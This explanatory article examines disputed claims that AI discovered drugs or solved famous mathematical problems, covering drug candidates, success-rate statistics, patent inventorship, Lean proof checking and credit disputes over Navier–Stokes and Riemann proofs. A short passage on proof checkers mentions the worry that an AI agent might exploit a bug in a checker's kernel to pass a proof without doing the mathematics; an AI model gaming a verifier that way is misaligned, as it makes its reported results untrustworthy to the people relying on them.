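A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes its function. They may start from a few weak "hits" in a large library of compounds, then make and test variants until they have a molecule that is potent, has little effect on other proteins and lasts long enough in the body. They test this candidate in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug. Clinical trials take about a decade and cost more than $1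 billion on average, and about 90% of drugs never get through them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026).

AI can help at nearly every step of drug discovery, and people have called drugs "AI-discovered" after at least four kinds of help. Software may search genetic data and published papers for a target that nobody has linked to the disease. It may generate the structure of a new molecule for a target that people have chosen. It may rank molecules that chemists have proposed, so that the chemists make only the most promising. Or it may match an existing drug with a disease it wasn't developed to treat, which the industry calls repurposing.

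These kinds of help address different risks. A repurposed drug has normally been through Phase 1, so its side effects are largely known. A new molecule for an established target may be toxic, but there is evidence that acting on the target helps patients. With a new molecule and a new target, neither the molecule's safety nor the benefit of acting on the target is established. IntuitionLabs quotes Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, who blames most failed projects on a poor choice of target or on toxicity in humans. If Lowe is right, software that only produces a better molecule for a known target is helping with the easier part of drug development.

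### Recursion and Exscientia

Recursion, a company in Utah, billed itself in July 2019 as the first AI company to enter human trials. Its software examines images of cells to see whether a drug makes diseased ones look healthy again, and the company has mostly looked for new uses for existing compounds. Critics pointed out that one of the drugs had come from the laboratory of a co-founder, Dean Li. Endpoints News' *The second, first AI developed drug enters the clinic* reports that Chris Gibson, the chief executive, readily conceded this. The concession doesn't quite refute the claim, which was about the company, because an AI company can enter trials with a drug that AI didn't find.

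PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that Recursion's lead drug, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, had disappointing results and that another drug had a setback, after which the company cut back its pipeline. Recursion is still testing REC-4881, which it licensed from the Japanese company Takeda after its software identified a possible use against an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps. Treated patients had a median 43% reduction in polyps over three months. AI had no part in designing this molecule either, but in this case it does seem to have found the new use.

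In January 2020, six months after Recursion's announcement, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma claimed to have brought the first AI-designed drug into the clinic. The drug was DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The word "designed" excluded Recursion's drug. Exscientia, which benefited from this distinction, gave journalists a quotation from Paul Workman, who ran the Institute of Cancer Research in London: "This is very different from the use of AI to repurpose drugs." The distinction is reasonable, because chemists had always separated new molecules from new uses for old ones, and making a new molecule is generally harder.

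Sumitomo supplied the target, a serotonin receptor in the brain called 5-HT1A. Exscientia's software generated and sifted millions of possible compounds to find ones that would fit the receptor. The partners said they had a molecule in less than 12 months, during which chemists made and tested 350 compounds. The molecule, DSP-1181, went through Phase 1 in Japan, and the partners then dropped it. IntuitionLabs, relying on a commercial database, says the drug's safety profile had been favourable. In 2024 Exscientia agreed to merge into Recursion, so both of these firsts now belong to the same company.

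### The haloperidol comparison

DSP-1181 was a new molecule, but it may not have been a very unusual one. CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues the world's published chemicals, examined the patents behind the first three Exscientia drugs to enter trials. The companies had not disclosed DSP-1181's exact structure, so CAS worked from the three molecules that one of the patents specifically claims. According to CAS's *AI drug discovery*, all three have the same skeleton of rings and connecting chains as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 1967, though the atoms in that skeleton may differ.

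The same patent gives activity data for 38 molecules, about a ninth of those the chemists had made. Of the 38, 58% have haloperidol's shape and another 21% have a shape found in 28 other approved drugs. The next two drugs gave similar results. For DSP-0038, intended for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease, 78% of 194 molecules have the shapes of approved drugs. The shapes in the patent for EXS21546, a cancer drug, don't match any approved medicine, but other companies had patented compounds with those shapes for the same target in the late 2000s.

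Even with the same skeleton, two drugs can do quite different things. Haloperidol mainly blocks dopamine receptors, whereas DSP-1181 activates a serotonin receptor. The patent office also granted the patent, which requires a molecule to be new and not obvious. Chemists without AI often reuse shapes that have worked before, which is a sensible choice. CAS does not report how often they do so for targets like these, so the 58% figure can't show that the software was less original than people are.

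The analysis undermines the impression, given by the phrase "millions of compounds", that the software searched widely and found something nobody would have thought of. CAS concluded that medicinal chemists would "more than likely" have identified these molecules by traditional methods. This does not refute the claim of a first, since a machine can design an ordinary molecule, or Exscientia's claim about speed, though the evidence for speed is the two companies' own statements.

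### Baricitinib

BenevolentAI, a London company, had a success that people seldom count. In early February 2020 its scientist Peter Richardson and colleagues proposed in a letter to *The Lancet* that baricitinib, an arthritis pill sold by Eli Lilly, might treat the new coronavirus. They had used the company's knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, many of them extracted by software from scientific papers. They did not write that AI had discovered a drug.

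The reasoning was based on AAK1, a human protein that helps viruses enter cells. The graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six bound AAK1 strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs with severe side effects. Baricitinib was much better tolerated, and a normal dose puts enough of it in the blood to affect AAK1. Richardson and colleagues suggested that it might reduce both viral entry and the inflammation that follows.

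Baricitinib modestly reduced deaths among patients hospitalised with COVID-19. In Britain's RECOVERY trial of more than 8,000 patients, 12% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those not given it. The FDA approved it for some hospitalised adults with COVID-19 in May 2022.

One objection to calling baricitinib the first AI-discovered drug is that chemists had already made the molecule and Lilly was already selling it. That objection is decisive only if "discovered" means "designed", since finding a new use for an existing drug can also count as discovery. BenevolentAI picked the right drug early, but a better objection is that its search may have picked it partly for the wrong reason. The search selected baricitinib for its effect on viral entry, whereas most specialists attribute the benefit to its effect on the immune system, which is also how it treats arthritis.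 Doctors were soon trying several other drugs that calm the immune system, so someone would probably have tried baricitinib too.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, has the strongest case if AI must have chosen the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *AI Meets IPF*, a post by Insilico's scientists, calls their trial the first clinical trial of an AI-designed drug that acts on a target identified by AI. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which led the trial, goes further and calls rentosertib "the world's first AI-discovered drug". That is false on most meanings of the phrase, because DSP-1181 and Recursion's drugs were in trials earlier. A scientific review, *The Shared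 Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, makes a much narrower claim, calling it "the world's first AI-designed TNIK inhibitor". That is fairly safe, since by Insilico's account no drug aimed at the protein TNIK had reached clinical trials before.

TNIK is an enzyme that passes signals inside cells. Ren and colleagues (2024) write in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they identified it as a target with a "predictive" AI approach and then generated the molecule with AI, taking roughly 18 months from choosing the target to nominating a candidate. An analysis by the law firm Steptoe quotes more detail from the paper. A program called PandaOmics searched for fibrosis targets and ranked TNIK first on the setting for this family of enzymes. Another program, Chemistry42, then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose structures.

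Between these steps, scientists chose the part of TNIK that the molecule should bind to, added a chemical constraint to narrow what the models returned, and decided which of the proposed molecules to make. Cancer researchers had already studied TNIK for years, and the software contributed the link to lung fibrosis. *AI Meets IPF* opens by describing a target and drug design "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". Insilico's own papers contradict only the word "entirely", and the rest of the claim is sound as far as the public record shows.

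The trial results are promising but limited. The randomised, double-blind Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took a placebo. About half also took one of the two standard drugs for the disease. The trial mainly tested safety. Rates of adverse events were similar in all the groups, although *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

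The result that made the news was a change in forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). Patients with this disease normally lose capacity, so any gain is striking, but the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from slightly below zero to almost 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. The measurement is also noisy. Two patients' readings shifted by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of the trial, several times the effect Insilico's scientists were looking for, so they also ran the analysis without those patients.

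Insilico skipped Phase 2b, the larger trial in which companies normally settle the dose, and took rentosertib straight to Phase 3 in China while it prepared to list its shares, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. The Phase 3 trial has a conventional design and will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, who said at the trial's launch that AI can shorten the search for a candidate to between 9 and 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The trial should show whether rentosertib works, but the result won't affect whether the drug counts as discovered by AI.

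### Zasocitinib

Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, may well be the first of these new molecules to reach pharmacies. In a Phase 3 trial against Sotyktu, an approved pill that works in a similar way, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review and is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

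BioSpace, a trade news site, describes the drug as "designed with AI". Takeda's head of the programme, Graham Heap, also credited AI, saying in Dermatology Times' *AI-Powered Innovation* (2024) that it had greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. But Schrödinger, the software company that designed the drug with Nimbus Therapeutics, credits physics in its own account, Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, and does not mention AI there.

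AI did not choose the target either. Nimbus chose TYK2, an enzyme in the immune system, in 2011 because genetic studies already linked it strongly to immune disease. The team first aimed at the enzyme's active site, which is nearly identical in three related enzymes, so a drug for one tends to hit the others. Then researchers at Bristol Myers Squibb, the company behind Sotyktu, published evidence that a drug could block TYK2 through a more distinctive site, and the team switched to it.

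The team relied on the same kind of computer simulation for both sites. The method, free energy perturbation, predicts whether molecule B will bind to a protein more tightly than a similar molecule A. A computer simulates the movements of the atoms while it gradually turns A into B, once in the protein's pocket and once in water, and works out the change in free energy each time. The difference in binding is

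ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B, in the protein) − ΔG(A→B, in water),

and if it is negative, B binds more tightly. A difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold change in binding strength at room temperature. The team assessed more than 13,000 compounds in this way, which Schrödinger says would have taken over five years in the laboratory.

The simulation calculates from physical laws, whereas the programs behind rentosertib learned from examples, so people who use "AI" to mean machine learning will say the simulation is not AI. But Deep Blue also won chiefly by calculating, and histories of AI still include its win. It is not obvious why a program that works through molecules should be treated differently from one that works through chess positions.

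If physical simulation counts as AI, it is hard to say why zasocitinib was the first drug discovered by AI rather than some earlier drug. Chemists have designed drugs with the help of computer models since the 1980s. Dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug that the FDA approved in the 1990s, came partly from calculations on the three-dimensional structure of its target. Schrödinger says that no one had used the method on this scale before, so someone could call zasocitinib the first "at scale", but only a specialist would have thought of that qualifier. Christopher Bunick, a Yale dermatologist who has studied the drug, called the molecule "in part, AI driven in its design", which is vague but hard to fault. If the FDA approves the drug in March, few headlines are likely to be as careful as Bunick.

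### Five drugs and three meanings

| Drug | Did AI find a new use? | Did AI choose the target? | Did AI design the molecule? | Furthest point by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion's first drugs | In part; one came from a founder's laboratory | No | No | Clinical trials, with disappointing results |
| DSP-1181 | No | No | Yes, with chemists | Phase 1, then dropped |
| Baricitinib | Yes, with scientists | No | No | FDA approval for COVID-19 in 2022 |
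| Rentosertib | No | Yes | Yes, with chemists | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | No | No | Only if physical simulation counts | FDA decision due in March 2027 |

The first AI-discovered drug to enter trials was Recursion's if finding a new use for an existing drug counts, DSP-1181 if AI must have designed the molecule, and rentosertib if AI must have both chosen the target and designed the molecule. All of these answers depend on what companies have chosen to announce. A start-up that sells itself as an AI company has a strong reason to publicize its use of AI, while a large drug maker has no particular reason to disclose which software helped its chemists in 2015.

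Peter Coveney, a chemist at University College London, said in a broadcast quoted by Scientific Computing World that whether AI discovered such drugs is "a debatable issue in its own right". He added that discovery is in any case followed by years of trials that AI has barely changed.

### Which drugs count in the success rates

The disagreement about the label also affects the statistics. The most quoted figures come from a 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today* by Madura Jayatunga of the Boston Consulting Group and colleagues. Of the drugs they counted, 24 had completed Phase 1 by December 2023, and 21 of those had succeeded. That is a success rate of 88%, against a historical average of 40–65%. In Phase 2 about 40% succeeded, similar to the rate for other drugs.

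Jayatunga and colleagues sampled the clinical pipelines of "AI-native" biotech companies, according to the consultancy's own summary (Meier, Markey and van Langen, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*). A drug was eligible because of the company behind it, and they then sorted the drugs by how AI had helped. The sample included repurposed drugs, which dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and made up about 15% of it by 2023.

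Choosing by company means that nobody has to judge how much AI went into each molecule, and a company can't quietly stop calling a drug "AI-discovered" once it has failed. But the rule measures a group of companies more than a method. It leaves out drugs that large firms found with AI in their own laboratories. It also includes repurposed drugs, which ought to do well in Phase 1 because that phase mainly tests safety and people have often taken these drugs before.

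A stricter rule could have a large effect. With 21 successes out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 97%, just above the historical range. If, hypothetically, eight of the 24 were repurposed drugs and all eight had succeeded, excluding them would leave 13 successes out of 16, or 81%. That rate is still high, but its interval would run from 54% to 96% and overlap with the historical range.

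Few drugs qualify if AI must also have found the target. According to IntuitionLabs, which relied on a summary of the paper, Jayatunga and colleagues found 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development. AI had found the targets of 24 drugs, and between three and nine of those targets were new. A success rate based on so few drugs would be very uncertain, since even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate of 48%.

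The same paper claims that AI could nearly double a drug's chance of getting through all its trials, from 5–10% to 9–18%. That chance is the product of the success rates in the three phases. AI drugs did no better than others in Phase 2 and had almost no Phase 3 results, so nearly all of the predicted increase comes from Phase 1. If the rule for counting drugs inflates the Phase 1 rate, it inflates the forecast in the same proportion.

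### Press releases and patents

When Insilico Medicine announced the Phase 3 trial, it described rentosertib as a medicine whose target "was identified with AI" and whose structure generative AI had designed. The company's two US patents on rentosertib name only human inventors. One covers a family of compounds that includes the drug, and the other covers ways of using a similar family to inhibit an enzyme.

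The patents name only human inventors because US law allows no others. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a natural person, but left open whether people can patent inventions they made with the help of AI. The Patent Office answered in guidance from November 2025 that no separate standard applies, and described AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors". Its test is whether a person had the whole claimed invention in mind, clearly enough for an ordinary specialist to make it. A list of human inventors is therefore not evidence that AI did little.

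The company also has opposite incentives in its press release and its patents. Investors and journalists are more interested in a drug that AI made, whereas a patent is safer when humans contributed more. Joanna Wang, Insilico's general counsel, writes in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* that the software produced a varied set of candidates and that choosing among them took "significant human expertise". This is probably accurate and fits what the company's scientists wrote about their choices, but it is also what a lawyer would want on record. The scientific papers are better evidence than the press release or the patents because they describe who did which step.

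Both versions could be true. As with oxygen, one party may produce something and another recognise its importance. If Chemistry42 generated the structure and a chemist chose it from the list, the software "designed" the molecule in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether the chemist "conceived" it in the legal sense.

Steptoe takes no position on whether Insilico's patents have a problem, but explains what would follow if they did. US law normally lets a patent owner correct a mistaken list of inventors. If the real inventor were a program, the list could not be corrected, because only people can be on it. In April 2026, in a case unrelated to AI, the same appeals court held that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and cannot be corrected. No court has yet decided how much of a molecule a person has to think of to count as its inventor. A competitor that wanted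 to copy rentosertib could argue that AI discovered it, and quote Insilico's press releases as evidence.

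## Mathematical problems first solved by AI

A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours, and hardly anyone disputes that the famous proofs AI systems produced in 2026 are correct. People argue about whether a problem was really open, how much of the work the machine did, and who deserves the credit. Some leading mathematicians also think the race for famous problems is bad for their subject.

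### Ten problems that were not open

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began posting claims about these problems on X, each larger than the last.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reprints the sequence. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck wrote that the company's GPT-5 model was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" one problem, in quotation marks, by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then reported that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Finally Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions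 to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated this. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Futurism's *Do the Math* relates, because the model had only found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

Bubeck and Sellke had described the finds accurately, but Weil's version dropped a few words and was inaccurate. "Listed as open" became "unsolved", although "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. "Found" was also ambiguous, because it can mean working out a solution or looking one up. The proofs were correct. The claim failed because the problems had already been solved, which no check of the proofs could have revealed.

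The search was still useful. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly by finding forgotten papers. In many cases, the models also combined known theorems into a proof that nobody had written down.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on a problem that was still open. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

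An internal OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI described an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", meaning that for some fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs exceeds *n*^(1+ε) however large *n* becomes. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that ε can be 0.014. The factor *n*^0.014 is about 1.2 for a million points, but for large enough *n* it exceeds the corresponding factor for the grid.

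This time OpenAI showed the proof to outsiders before announcing it. Nine mathematicians checked it and wrote a shorter version for human readers. One of them was Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues say that the argument relies crucially on ideas that may, at least in retrospect, belong to earlier mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. OpenAI asked for this companion paper, but the nine had their own reputations to protect, and anyone in the field can read the proof.

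In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Tim Gowers calls the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it the first result an AI has produced autonomously that he finds "exciting in itself". His claim allows for earlier autonomous results that he did not find exciting, and for exciting ones in which people did more of the work.

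An essay on the website of the MAA, an American association for mathematics teaching, credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and with having kept applying known methods until it had a counterexample. The essay adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can work for longer "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. Several of the experts also noted that a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically much richer. The counterexample settles the conjecture but doesn't answer Erdős's original question of how many pairs there can be. The best upper bound is still of the order of *n*^(4/3), so the true maximum lies somewhere between that and *n*^1.014.

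### What a check in Lean establishes

Nine experts could read the unit distance proof, but some later AI proofs run to millions of lines, and mathematicians rely on formal proof for those. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formalising Thomas Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and half a million lines.

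Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the system mathematicians use most to check proofs by computer. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. Authors can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Since 2026, AI has been able to translate ordinary proofs into Lean quickly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, produced 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

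Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves its stated theorem, but people still have to check that this is the theorem they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog about Lean. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. This mistake is fairly harmless because Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

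In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI never said that every Lean file covers its paper's main theorem, but a reader who sees the two together will easily assume that the code verifies the paper.

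Checking the statement can be hard even for specialists. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. A wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

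The kernel can also have errors. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI agent would exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has seen no agent do this unless asked to. The defence is to run a proof through several checkers by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

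### Navier–Stokes: who knew what, and when

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which has four versions of the problem. Solving A or B means proving that blowup never happens without an outside force, and solving C or D means giving an example of blowup under a smooth outside force.

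On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an example that settles statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a Lean proof. In the example, a fluid at rest begins to swirl under a smooth force, and the swirl shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. According to Scientific American, Navier–Stokes was only the second Millennium problem to be solved.

About 12 hours earlier, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released results on closely related problems. One result showed that a smooth force can cause blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Both teams used the ideas of two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa stack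 infinitely many well-behaved flows into a cascade that blows up. Each flow needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, which is why they had not won the prize. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth. Fefferman calls the pair in Spain the heroes of the story.

Buckmaster's account starts a year earlier. He and Alpöge were working privately, without their employers, and used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had the Euler result on 15 August and a Lean check of it on 22 August, and were rewriting the proof so that people could read it. In early September they heard that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there on 3 September and spoke to Bubeck and that mathematician on 6 September. By his account, they first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, but it then emerged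 that a whole team had worked on it and had begun only after hearing about his progress. Live Science quotes his reaction to learning that the result used an outside force: "it was a bright red flag." He said almost nobody else was working along that line.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the same order of events. The company says it heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents, which are copies of the model that work and exchange messages on their own, took each of the four versions of Navier–Stokes. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem with no external force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to agents it moved over from other problems. A group of about 10,000 reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours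 after the start. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

The outside force is weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster thought. Versions C and D both include one, so a team that assigns agents to all four versions will try one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

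It is harder to judge from outside what data the model was trained on. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and when Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on them, he got no answer. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026), OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, it rules out influence from the most important prompts, because the breakthrough on Euler came in mid-August. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

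OpenAI's published account supports Buckmaster on the amount of human help. OpenAI staff chose the warm-up problems, moved agents between projects, pooled the best ideas from different groups and switched to a newer version of the model during the work.

OpenAI also admits that the rumour prompted its effort. The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, not a Millennium problem. But a company that hears a problem has been solved learns that spending millions of dollars on computing may pay off, even if it sees none of the mathematics. The pair's progress therefore helped to cause OpenAI's proof even if nobody at OpenAI saw any of their work.

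Who proved what is much clearer, and OpenAI concedes the first row of the table.

| Blowup result | Who proved it | Timing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with several AI models | Proof 15 August, release 7 September |
| Euler, with no force | OpenAI's agents | Announcement 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | OpenAI's agents | Proof 5 September, release 8 September |
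| Navier–Stokes, with no force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI | Release 20 November |

The last result is the strongest of the four, but it got little attention. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released something even more astonishing on the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers *s*. It says that ζ(*s*) is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The locations of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The sum of log *p* over every power of a prime *p* up to *X* is close to *X*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error is never much larger than √*X*.

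Anthropic had already asked Claude to solve the problem directly. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude had failed but had produced a new partial result, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined.

The successful attempt ran from early October to 16 November, and Alpöge describes it as a collaboration. It started from Sergei Stepanov's method for an analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the solutions of certain equations. The method uses a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, but if each zero has multiplicity *M* (meaning that the polynomial's first *M* − 1 derivatives are also zero there), it has at most *D*/*M*. A high multiplicity therefore gives a tight bound on the number of solutions. The method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate them.

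Alpöge suggested combining two approaches that he had seen work in a simplified setting, and steered the search to the corresponding case of the real problem. There the pair replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For sums up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge singled out as the line that would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's statement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also admitted that he had little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses.

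Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October, so the proof also owes something to a competitor. Claude compiled the timeline, and no outsider watched the work. The account of who did what therefore rests on the two collaborators' word, although Alpöge gave away more credit than he had to.

He released no paper in English, only 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. In Mathlib, the hypothesis is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is included because the true function is infinite at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. Dozens of people compiled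 the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the files with instructions for repeating the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Con-leche check took just over three minutes on a large computer. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, as did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. Their use of Claude Code matters little, because the checkers determine the result and anyone can run them.

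Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on why this case differs from earlier ones. Until then, a sceptic could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. In September, for example, OpenAI had tried every open Millennium problem and solved one. But for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch.

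### Who signs the proof

Mathematicians have no settled custom for crediting AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) names both, and Mowshowitz puts Claude first. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta, November 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians support, reserves credit for humans. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs its papers as a company. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI.

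The best argument for crediting only humans is that an author should be able to explain the work and answer for its mistakes. That argument is weaker for the Riemann proof, because its human author could not yet explain large parts of it. Human-only credit can also hide how much a machine did, as the inventor lists on drug patents do.

A company's signature shows who is responsible for a proof but hides the people who chose the problems and directed the agents. Naming the model shows more clearly who wrote the proof, but it is also free advertising. Claude has no career to advance, so the recognition that Merton saw as a scientist's reward goes to Anthropic. None of these customs gives much credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose contribution to the Navier–Stokes proof is acknowledged only in citations and other people's praise.

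### When a person chose the approach

Human help before the games did not make Deep Blue's win any less its own, but help during a game would have. If the same distinction is applied to proofs, a problem counts as "solved by AI" only if nobody supplied a mathematical idea after the AI was given the problem.

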